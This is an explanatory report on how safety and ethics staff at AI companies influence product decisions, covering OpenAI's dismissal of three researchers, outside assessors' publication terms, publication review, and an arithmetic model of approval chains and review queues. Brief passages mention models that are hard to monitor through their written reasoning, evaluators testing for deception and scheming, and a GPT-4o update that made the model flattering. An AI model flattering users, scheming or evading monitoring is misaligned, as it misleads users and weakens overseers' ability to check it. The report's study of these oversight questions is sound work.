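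Repeated reorganisation can make long safety projects hard to plan, even if each new structure is sensible, because the team that approves two years of research may last only one. The Next Web counted Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, though that count depends on accepting the Financial Times's account. According to CTech, one person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that OpenAI was not concentrating enough.

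### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers often need to work with people outside the company, because outsiders can find faults that insiders have missed or have reasons to overlook. In summer 2026 OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR published a detailed report in late August. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

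Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a letter published on 8 October, he and his two colleagues maintained that he had believed he was acting within OpenAI's policies and norms.

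Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before acting, and some new designs make this harder. The letter said that executives and board members supported this work, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted his view that OpenAI had dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

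Wang's case seems to have been different. She said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department did not act on her request to remove it. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), drawing on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC.

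All three denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about how hard Astra was to monitor. In their letter, they described the Hugging Face investigation as "without precedent" and argued that OpenAI's internal policies "were being developed in real time". If so, an employee could have followed the rules as they were understood at the time and still broken the version that managers adopted days later.

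OpenAI gave a very different account. Besides its public statement about policy violations, it told TechCrunch that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, which suggests that such sharing was part of its case against the researchers. However, its statement to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

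Both sides could be right about the policies. OpenAI may have had clear general rules against sharing confidential research, while the rules for an outside investigation of a break-in were new and changing. An employee could then have thought his assignment permitted a message that the general rules prohibited. It would matter whether a manager had approved the message and had the authority to do so.

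OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, which policy each of them broke, or whether their cases involved the same conduct. It may have legitimate reasons to withhold this, since details of a personnel investigation can expose private information and lead to lawsuits. The researchers have reasons to present their conduct favourably. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review that had tested either side's account. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without the messages and the policies in force at the time.

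Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know what caused it. According to the letter, former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". A researcher who had planned to send METR a puzzling test result might now ask a lawyer first, and the answer might come after the model's release. OpenAI could reduce this risk without discussing the three cases by publishing a list of what a designated contact may share and naming the person who approves exceptions.

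The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, for assessments inside the company.

### What the outside assessors may publish

Under the November agreements, OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can see. Assessors may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

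Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms that Apollo disclosed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

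A stricter rule applies to what employees tell the assessors. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during training, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either get OpenAI to attest to it formally or confirm it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo can't confirm the claim, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

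This rule makes sense because engineers misremember things and a casual remark could become a damaging headline. But it also lets OpenAI keep an unverified claim out of the report by refusing to confirm it, though the company can't hide that it refused. This partial veto is weaker when assessors can search the records themselves.

Like the researchers who criticised the programme to NPR, Mowshowitz thought it fell short of Altman's promise. But he welcomed it because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and the chosen assessors were credible. He was less sure about the role of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

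Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the general expectations OpenAI set out in September include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers often accept this delay, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. The delay becomes a problem when the company can extend it without limit. A fixed period gives the company time to fix the flaw and lets the assessor publish when the period ends, even if the flaw remains.

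### Approval for a company's own papers

Researchers at an AI company usually need permission to publish. A reviewer may look for trade secrets, private data, dangerous instructions or statements that could embarrass the company. Some of these checks protect the public, but the review can also delay a warning that people at other companies need.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Current and former researchers described more layers of approval and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some also said that the company had become more reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look bad beside competitors' models.

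In one reported case that directly concerned safety, DeepMind allegedly stopped a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because releasing it might look like a hostile act against a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers about security flaws, and said it regularly published such work under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company a chance to fix a flaw first. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and contributing to the wider research community.

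DeepMind has an understandable commercial motive for the embargo. It published the research behind several methods that competitors later turned into products, and a six-month wait protects part of its investment. For most papers the wait does little harm to the public. It does more harm when a paper reports a weakness shared by many models, because several companies may release new models with the same weakness in those six months. A company could reduce that harm by exempting safety findings from the embargo, while still holding back details that would help an attacker.

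Former OpenAI staff have described similar pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

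Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness group, gave a milder account when he resigned in October 2024. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's policies. But the company had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he considered important. He did not accuse anyone of suppressing a particular result, but several reviewers with reasonable concerns can together delay a paper until its author gives up.

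### The decision not to call the police

Safety staff sometimes want the company to act on a single user. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated what to do about the account in 2025. Some believed the messages indicated a risk of real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI said the account had not met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the attack, the company contacted the police with information about the account.

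The employees therefore had a say in two very different decisions. Banning the account was ordinary enforcement within the company, but reporting to the police meant giving the state a person's private conversations, and the employees who wanted a report had to persuade their leaders. The ban was also less effective than it seemed, because OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

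OpenAI defended its strict standard by arguing that reporting people too readily could distress young users and their families and invade their privacy. Many people write violent fiction or express anger without meaning to hurt anyone. In a hypothetical case where two of 1,000 flagged accounts belonged to future attackers, reporting every account would send the police to 998 people who posed no such danger. But a rule that required a stated target and date might produce only five reports and miss both attackers.

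The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. Officers had visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. Messages that seemed too vague to OpenAI's leaders might have meant more to an officer who knew this history. A report might still have changed nothing, since eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

OpenAI changed its rule after the attack. In a letter to the Canadian government at the end of February 2026, it said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user who poses an imminent risk may never mention a target, a method or a time to ChatGPT. It also said it had brought in experts on mental health and behaviour to help assess difficult cases, and promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. In April, Altman apologised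 to the town for not alerting the police. Families of victims have sued the company.

Employees can argue more easily for a referral under the new criteria, since they no longer have to show that a user has named a target or a date. OpenAI did not announce that they could make a referral when their leaders disagree. Such a right would have let the employees who were worried in June 2025 send the report, but it would also let one mistaken employee send the police to an innocent person's home. A company could limit that danger by requiring two trained reviewers to agree. Their decision would stand unless a senior person gave written reasons for stopping it within a few hours.

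## How staff without a veto influence products

Most safety staff can't stop a launch, so they have to persuade the people who can. Several research teams have interviewed technology workers about how they do this. Most of the interviewees worked on what companies call AI ethics or responsible AI, which covers problems such as unfair results for some groups of users, loss of privacy and harmful content. Few of them seem to have tested for the catastrophic risks that safety teams at OpenAI or Anthropic focus on, but they had the same advisory role.

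### The studies and their limits

Three of the studies concern responsible AI staff. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked what helped or hindered this work. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) examined why large companies often failed to act on their published principles. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked whether ethics staff changed products.

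The other two papers had a wider scope. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers of all kinds what they did when their work troubled them. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, assessed a multinational company made up of largely independent businesses. They don't name the company, but five of them worked for the luxury group LVMH.

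| Study | Period | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 people at 19 organisations | Recommendations from other participants |
| Ali and colleagues | About 2022 | 25 people, 21 of them ethics staff | Direct messages and referrals |
| Widder and colleagues | From May 2022 | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Public posts and a developer meetup |
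| Ahlawat and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 26 people at 8 companies | LinkedIn, personal networks and referrals |
| Jafari Meimandi and colleagues | June 2024 to May 2025 | Staff at one company with over 50 business units | The company chose which AI systems to assess |

The participants in the first four studies chose to take part, and many others refused. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and some who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The studies may therefore be missing the people with the most serious stories, as well as contented staff who saw no reason to talk.

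Most of the accounts also come from one side of the bargaining. A product manager might remember the same meetings as vague worries raised too late to be useful. Because the companies are anonymous, readers can't check whether a product that skipped review later harmed anyone.

None of the studies measured what happened to the products. When Ahlawat and colleagues asked what product teams finally decided, many participants admitted they had little insight into this. The interviews can show how persuasion succeeds or fails, but not how often. The four older studies predate OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, so conditions at the leading AI developers may now be different.

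### Finding out about a product

An ethics team first has to learn what the company is building. At the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, product teams often did not have to share their plans. Ethics staff made friends in product groups and gave workshops to make themselves known, which took time away from testing. One participant said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Even when staff knew about a model, they could struggle to understand it because its documentation was poor and the engineers who built it had left.

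Product managers may not know that their company's ethics team exists. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the rest of the interviews. A director at another large company said he had never needed its fairness team, because a small team couldn't keep auditing every product and each product team had its own standards. He was right about the limits of a small team, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms.

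Ethics staff hear about new products through friendships, which each reorganisation can break up. One intern told Ali and colleagues that he had three managers in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had tried.

The search is harder still in a decentralised company. At the company that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues assessed, more than 50 business units each decided which AI systems to build and use. A company-wide charter set out principles such as fairness and privacy, but in 2024 the company was still developing central checks on whether the units followed it. The researchers found that units interpreted the charter differently and that accountability for risks was inconsistent. However, the company's central staff had helped to develop more than half of the AI systems, so they probably saw those systems earlier than they would have with only a charter.

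### Getting invited in time

Once ethics staff know about a product, they usually need an invitation to examine it. Those who spoke to Ali and colleagues mostly had no authority to require a review. They worked closely with product teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or hostile. Focusing on willing teams is a sensible use of limited time, but it may leave the riskiest products unexamined, since careless teams are less likely to ask for help.

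Teams often invited staff without a veto only after training the model, shortly before launch. Suppose a company has built a tool that ranks job applicants, and a test shows that it marks down people who took time off to raise children. Collecting better data would take ten weeks, retraining the model three weeks, and adding a rule that ignores gaps in employment two days. Someone who joins the project at the start can ask for any of these, but two weeks before launch they can get only the rule unless the company moves the date.

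Late requests also cause resentment. One of the ethics workers, whom the researchers call Gabriel, thought much of the anger would disappear if the conversation happened early, when the team could still change direction easily. Without early conversations, the habit of late review may reinforce itself, because a product team that has known ethics review only as a last-minute delay has a reason to put it off even longer next time.

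A few companies have made early review compulsory. Product teams fill in an impact assessment at the start, and a committee examines any product with a sensitive use. Staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said the review process they built was optional at first, and they had to chase teams to take part. Later, with support from senior leaders, it became a required step before release, like the existing privacy and security reviews. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports Ali's warning that product teams might treat the form as a box-ticking exercise, agreeing to the easy steps and ignoring questions that need thought.

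A compulsory review means staff are consulted, but it doesn't let them decide. One applied scientist, whose company had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures, was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

### Bargaining over fixes

Ethics staff have much more control over finding problems than over fixing them, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. Measuring a problem seldom disrupts a product team's work, but fixing it may take engineers off other work or delay the launch. One company added a fairness score to the system it used to compare versions of a product, so engineers could see the score beside their business results. An interviewee said that getting them to act on it was harder.

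So ethics staff bargain with the product team. They agree that some fixes must happen before launch and schedule others for later releases. Ethics staff gain at least some protection for users and stay on good terms with the product team. But the product team must then weigh each promised fix against new features for the next release, and may postpone it repeatedly if it isn't among the team's official goals.

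Bargaining also favours fixes that are quick to make. One interviewee had stopped spending much time on recommendations such as collecting new data and focused on what a team could still do at the end. Another thought product teams would choose superficial repairs "9 times out of 10" if responsible AI staff weren't involved. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other systems.

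Staff without a veto sometimes lose a dispute over one feature but still win more caution elsewhere in the product. In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team found the feature exciting and wanted to sell it. It kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

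Some ethics staff think product managers should make the final decision. The applied scientist who had worked on the major launch was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics for speed, but still thought managers should decide, because a model must also be useful and affordable. Others accepted that a company can't remove every fault before release and sometimes has to see how people use a product. One agreed with an employer's decision to market a new technology as highly experimental.

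### Arguments that work, and what they leave out

Ethics staff often have more influence when they don't mention ethics. A worker whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This argument works well when an unfair fault also annoys customers, such as a speech system's failure to recognize some accents.

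The argument is much weaker when few users are affected. An engineer working on information reliability wanted to promote better local civic content. The product team resisted because that "little sliver of content" wouldn't improve its main results. At the same company, executives considered reducing all political and civic content to make the service more entertaining, and the engineer's team had to argue that some of it was valuable to society.

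An appeal to customer satisfaction can count against safety when users like the harmful behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering did well with the users who tried it, so such an appeal would have supported the launch.

Regulation gives ethics staff a stronger argument. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a lawyer says the law requires a change, this overrides "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Staff could also point to the cost of a lawsuit. Some companies created well-funded teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer because of existing or expected laws.

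But teams then tend to work mainly on what the law requires. Several participants complained that compliance had taken over their teams' goals and left too few people for other work, such as explaining a model's decisions to users or giving users more control. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem was unlikely to create legal risk soon and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

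Staff can also use bad publicity, or the fear of it, to get attention. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. During a crisis, such as a scandal or unrest around an election, product teams may let ethics staff make changes the teams would normally refuse. One engineer turned an emergency measure for sensitive content into a lasting project. However, a crisis usually comes after people have been hurt, and arguments based on publicity do little about harms journalists are unlikely to notice.

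Product teams also tend to want numbers. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users active had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more money than limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there. Engineers asked another interviewee whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% was good enough, though no law or agreed standard set a threshold. If a company requires proof before it acts, the product stays the same while staff look for it, even when the harm is plausible and a fix would be cheap.

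None of these arguments covers harms that are rare, hard to measure, legal and profitable. Such a harm could arise if a chatbot slowly made some lonely users more dependent on it. Its makers might see longer conversations and satisfied customers, while the ethics team would have only a few worrying transcripts and no rule to cite.

### Escalating, and what it costs

If bargaining fails, staff can take the problem to someone more senior, but this works only if that person will confront the product team. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch, because people at the top had no incentive to do so. Stanford HAI gives the same reason for managers refusing to delay launches for ethics fixes.

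The engineers surveyed by Widder and colleagues had tried several ways to escalate their concerns. One was worried about a project to identify people from photographs. He told his managers that the team was too small for it and proposed an easier system that would only check whether two pictures showed the same person. They agreed, which made the product less dangerous. But he hadn't convinced them that surveillance was a reason to drop the original plan, so they could return to it once they had more staff.

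Another engineer thought that a hurried update to hospital software would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A third engineer objected that rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance, and suggested marking borderline cases for further checks. The client rejected the idea, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

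Refusing work or quitting doesn't necessarily stop a project. When one engineer turned down a contract on ethical grounds, the company hired someone else, and the engineer later thought it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. But another engineer believed his departure had probably ended a project, because nobody else on the team could get the models working.

Many people never raise their objections with their manager. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, yet most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. The survey covered developers in general, and safety staff may speak up more often because finding problems is their job.

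Staff with concerns about their work can suffer severely. An engineer in Widder's study was so distressed by what his employer asked of him that he vomited in the car park before work, and another spent weeks in bed with depression after trying and failing to escalate a concern. A third said a director had told him his career in the aid sector was more or less over. People with families to support had more to lose, as did immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs.

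Ethics staff face an extra difficulty because delivering bad news is part of their work. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started his company's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and to have no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Several participants said the pressure was worse for women and people from ethnic minorities, who often felt a stronger duty to speak.

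Companies may not reward the work either. Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did it outside their official jobs, and some volunteers didn't know how to present it in their performance reviews. At a workshop the researchers held later, several groups said that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should have the right to stop an AI system without being overruled.

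### Researchers whom companies can't easily replace

Some employees have influence because their company would struggle without them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that competition for the best AI researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of these researchers can criticise their employer's strategy in public and could quickly find work at a rival. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation if they wanted to keep such people.

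The researchers have had some success. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Lovely (2026) credited pressure from staff, drawing on internal messages, in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

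OpenAI welcomed the internal debate but said it ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. Curi also noted that executives were responding to public hostility towards AI and a series of safety incidents. They expected some regulation anyway, so they had reason to help shape it. This makes it hard to tell how much difference the researchers made.

These victories also concern politics, and none involved researchers stopping a launch. The case closest to a product decision is at Anthropic, where researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A company can give up a donation without much harm to its business, but it may lose customers to a rival if it delays its best model.

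By November the disagreement extended to the models themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who warned that AI's power was dangerously outgrowing people's ability to control it. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) summarised the report and described a split between ordinary researchers and executives over the pace of development. Some researchers were confident that people could keep control of much more capable models, while others wanted to pause training new ones. This division among researchers weakens any threat to leave, because a company can carry on with the people who agree with it.

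Both companies kept developing more powerful systems, although they restricted access to some. Their leaders argue that AI could bring medical breakthroughs and that China might overtake the United States if American companies held back. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Hubinger may have influenced him, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Amodei has since promised that Anthropic won't speed up training or deployment until it is confident enough in its models' safety, which leaves the company to decide when it is confident enough.

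Not all safety staff have this leverage. A researcher who studies why models deceive people may also know how to train them, and several companies would compete to hire that person. A programme manager, a policy reviewer or a tester on a short contract is usually easier to replace. Savings and immigration status also matter, because a threat to resign is credible only if the person could manage without the job.

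Even a safety researcher who is hard to replace may have less power than a colleague who builds the models. Losing the person who runs a large training project may delay the next model, while losing the person who reviews it may remove an objection and let it come out sooner. Safety staff may therefore gain more by convincing the people who build models than by threatening to quit. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns but stayed at the company, so executives had to keep working with them.

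Being well known gives staff limited protection. Several participants in Ali's study cited the widely reported departure of Timnit Gebru, a well-known AI ethics researcher, from Google as a warning of what could happen to them. Curi treated OpenAI's dismissal of three employees as a sign that the company would tolerate only some dissent, although OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

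Threatening to resign is also a poor way to handle everyday safety problems. A researcher might risk their job over one model that seems dangerous, but not over every missing filter or shortened test. A researcher who does resign loses access to the next model's test results and the chance to argue about them before the launch.

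## A worked model of approvals and waiting

An approval rule applies to every proposal, while staff who win an argument over one launch have to start again with the next. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show how such a rule affects good and bad proposals, how long proposals wait, and when waiting does more good than harm. The numbers are invented unless a source is named.

### Two approvals or one

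Reviewers sometimes reject good proposals and approve bad ones, and the approval structure determines how these mistakes combine. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a proposal needs every reviewer's approval, with a polyarchy, in which any one reviewer can approve it.

Suppose a reviewer approves a safe launch with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If a launch needs approval from two such reviewers, who judge independently, a safe launch passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If approval from either reviewer is enough, a launch is blocked only when both reject it. A safe launch then passes with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36.

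| Approval needed (invented numbers) | Safe launches that pass | Unsafe launches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two reviewers | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two reviewers | 99% | 36% |
| Any two of three reviewers | 97% | 10% |

The second required approval cuts false approvals from 20% to 4%, but it raises false rejections from 10% to 19%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many launches are unsafe and how much harm they do. If 10 launches in every 100 are unsafe, the second approval stops 1.6 more unsafe launches on average and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. It is then worthwhile if an unsafe launch does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that might help someone make a weapon easily meets that condition, but a new colour scheme probably doesn't.

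If only one launch in 100 is unsafe, an unsafe launch has to cost about 56 times as much before the second approval is worthwhile. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derived the general rule that an organisation should require more agreement when the proposals it receives are worse.

Requiring two approvals out of three produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than using a single reviewer, but it takes more of the reviewers' time. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), structures between the two extremes can likewise reach combinations of errors that neither extreme can, but they require consulting more people. A company could save some reviewer time by calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which in this example happens for 18% of safe launches and 32% of unsafe ones.

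### The same chain applied to a safety fix

Suppose a safety team has written a useful filter for a live product, and company rules require three managers to approve any change. Each manager independently approves a useful fix with probability 0.7. The probability that all three approve the filter is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%.

Each of the three managers approves seven useful fixes out of ten, so none of them would seem obstructive, but together they block about two-thirds of useful fixes. When one manager approves a useful fix, at least one of the other two blocks it 51% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz suggested that this kind of arithmetic may help explain why people in apparently important positions feel powerless. More important decisions need approval from more people, so each person's approval counts for less.

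The safety team can resubmit a fix after a rejection. If the managers judge it afresh each time, approval takes about three attempts on average, or nearly six weeks at two weeks per attempt. Product teams can also resubmit, so an unsafe launch with a 4% chance of passing two reviewers has an 18% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, unless the reviewers remember why they rejected it.

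The approval chain that controls launches therefore also blocks safeguards, much as the signature rule in the memory-feature example delayed the fix for the leak.

If the company let any one of the three managers approve a fix, 97% of useful fixes would pass, but more faulty fixes would pass too. If each manager passes a faulty fix with probability 0.2, at least one of the three will pass it 49% of the time. This may be acceptable for a filter that an engineer can switch off within minutes, but it would be reckless for a change that nobody can undo.

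Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same aims and disagrees only because their information differs. But managers who would lose sales because of a filter may reject it even when they understand the evidence. Better test reports would then do little to raise the 0.7, and the safety team would have to change the managers' incentives or find someone else to approve the fix.

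### When reviewers make the same mistake

The 4% figure assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. But in a company, they may read the same summary from the product team, use the same tests and talk to each other before they decide.

Suppose that for half of all launches the reviewers rely so heavily on the same summary that they always agree, and for the other half they judge independently. Two required approvals then let through an unsafe launch with probability (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.12, three times the 0.04 the company would expect if it assumed the reviewers always judged independently.

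Pressure can have the same effect even when reviewers share no evidence. If the chief executive has announced a launch date, each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe product might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Requiring two approvals would then let through 36% of unsafe products instead of 4%. Requiring a third approval from a reviewer under the same pressure would lower this only to 22%. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to reviewers who share this kind of bias.

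Reviewers may also become less careful because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. If requiring a second signature makes each reviewer pass 40% of unsafe launches, the pair lets through 16%, only slightly less than one careful reviewer would.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much such mistakes overlap when the reviewers are AI models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve factual claims, mathematics solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When the same model voted several times, it nearly always repeated its mistakes, so a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one vote. Mistakes overlapped less between models from different families, but their average correlation was still about 0.6, where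 0 means that the models err independently and 1 means that they always err together.

Human reviewers' errors may overlap more or less than this. The result applies most directly to a company that asks several AI models to check a product and treats their agreement as independent confirmation. Li and Hai also show that if reviewers' errors overlap more on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can become weaker evidence of quality, because all the reviewers may have made the same mistake.

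About four-fifths of the improvement they found came from choosing how many approvals to require based on how bad each mistake would be, instead of always requiring a majority. The rest came from allowing for errors that reviewers share. A company that requires the same number of signatures for every decision may therefore gain more by varying the number than by finding perfectly independent reviewers.

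The company can still easily make its reviewers more independent by having one of them run separate tests and having both write down their decisions before they discuss the launch.

### Why review queues suddenly become long

So far a proposal has either passed or failed, but it also has to wait its turn. Suppose one review team can decide ten proposals a week on average, and proposals arrive at random. If the lengths of reviews vary widely and the team takes proposals in order, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to decision:

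time in weeks = 1 ÷ (capacity per week − arrivals per week).

With eight arrivals a week, the average total time is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a week. With 9.5 arrivals, it is 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two weeks. The review itself takes half a working day in both cases, and the rest is waiting.

| Arrivals per week (invented; capacity is ten) | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided proposals |
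|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

The time rises so steeply because the team can't save unused hours for later. If nothing arrives on Tuesday and four proposals arrive on Thursday, the team can't use Tuesday's free time to review them. A team with plenty of free time soon clears the backlog, but a team that is busy 95% of the time may still be working through it when the next group arrives. Some proposals also take far longer than the average. At 9.5 arrivals a week, about one in seven takes more than four weeks.

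Managers can easily cause this by trying to avoid waste. *Six Myths of Product Development* (Harvard Business Review, 2012) describes a drug company that judged its animal-testing department on how fully it used its resources. The department stayed busy, and scientists waited three to four months for tests that took little more than a week. According to the article, when work is unpredictable, adding 5% more can double the time needed to complete it. In the table above, going from 9 to 9.5 arrivals has about that effect.

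A little extra capacity can help just as much. If the review team that receives 9.5 proposals a week could decide 11 instead of 10, the average time to a decision would fall from two weeks to about five days. According to Harvard Business Review, the manufacturer 3M has long scheduled its product developers at 85% of their capacity to leave room for surprises.

When teams review a proposal one after another, their delays add up. If three teams each take two weeks, a proposal that passes all three takes six. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee whose members evaluate a proposal at the same time loses less time than a hierarchy that passes it upwards. But a hierarchy saves work, because reviewers at higher levels never see the proposals that lower levels reject. A company short of reviewers may therefore prefer a hierarchy even though it is slower.

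The formula gives a long-run average, but proposals at AI companies rarely arrive at a steady rate. Many may come in during the weeks before a big product event, when waits could be much longer than the average. If proposals keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, there is no long-run average, because the queue grows until people withdraw proposals, skip the review or hurry the reviewers.

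### Triage and its risks

A company can also review urgent proposals first. Suppose one of the 9.5 weekly proposals is an urgent safety fix, and the team starts on it right after the review in progress. Urgent fixes then get a decision in about one working day on average. Other proposals take 2.2 weeks instead of 2, which is only about a working day longer.

This works because few proposals are urgent. If product teams learn to use the label and five of the 9.5 proposals carry it, those five take about a day and a half, while the rest take nearly four weeks. If every proposal carries it, the average returns to two weeks and the safety fix is no longer approved faster than the others.

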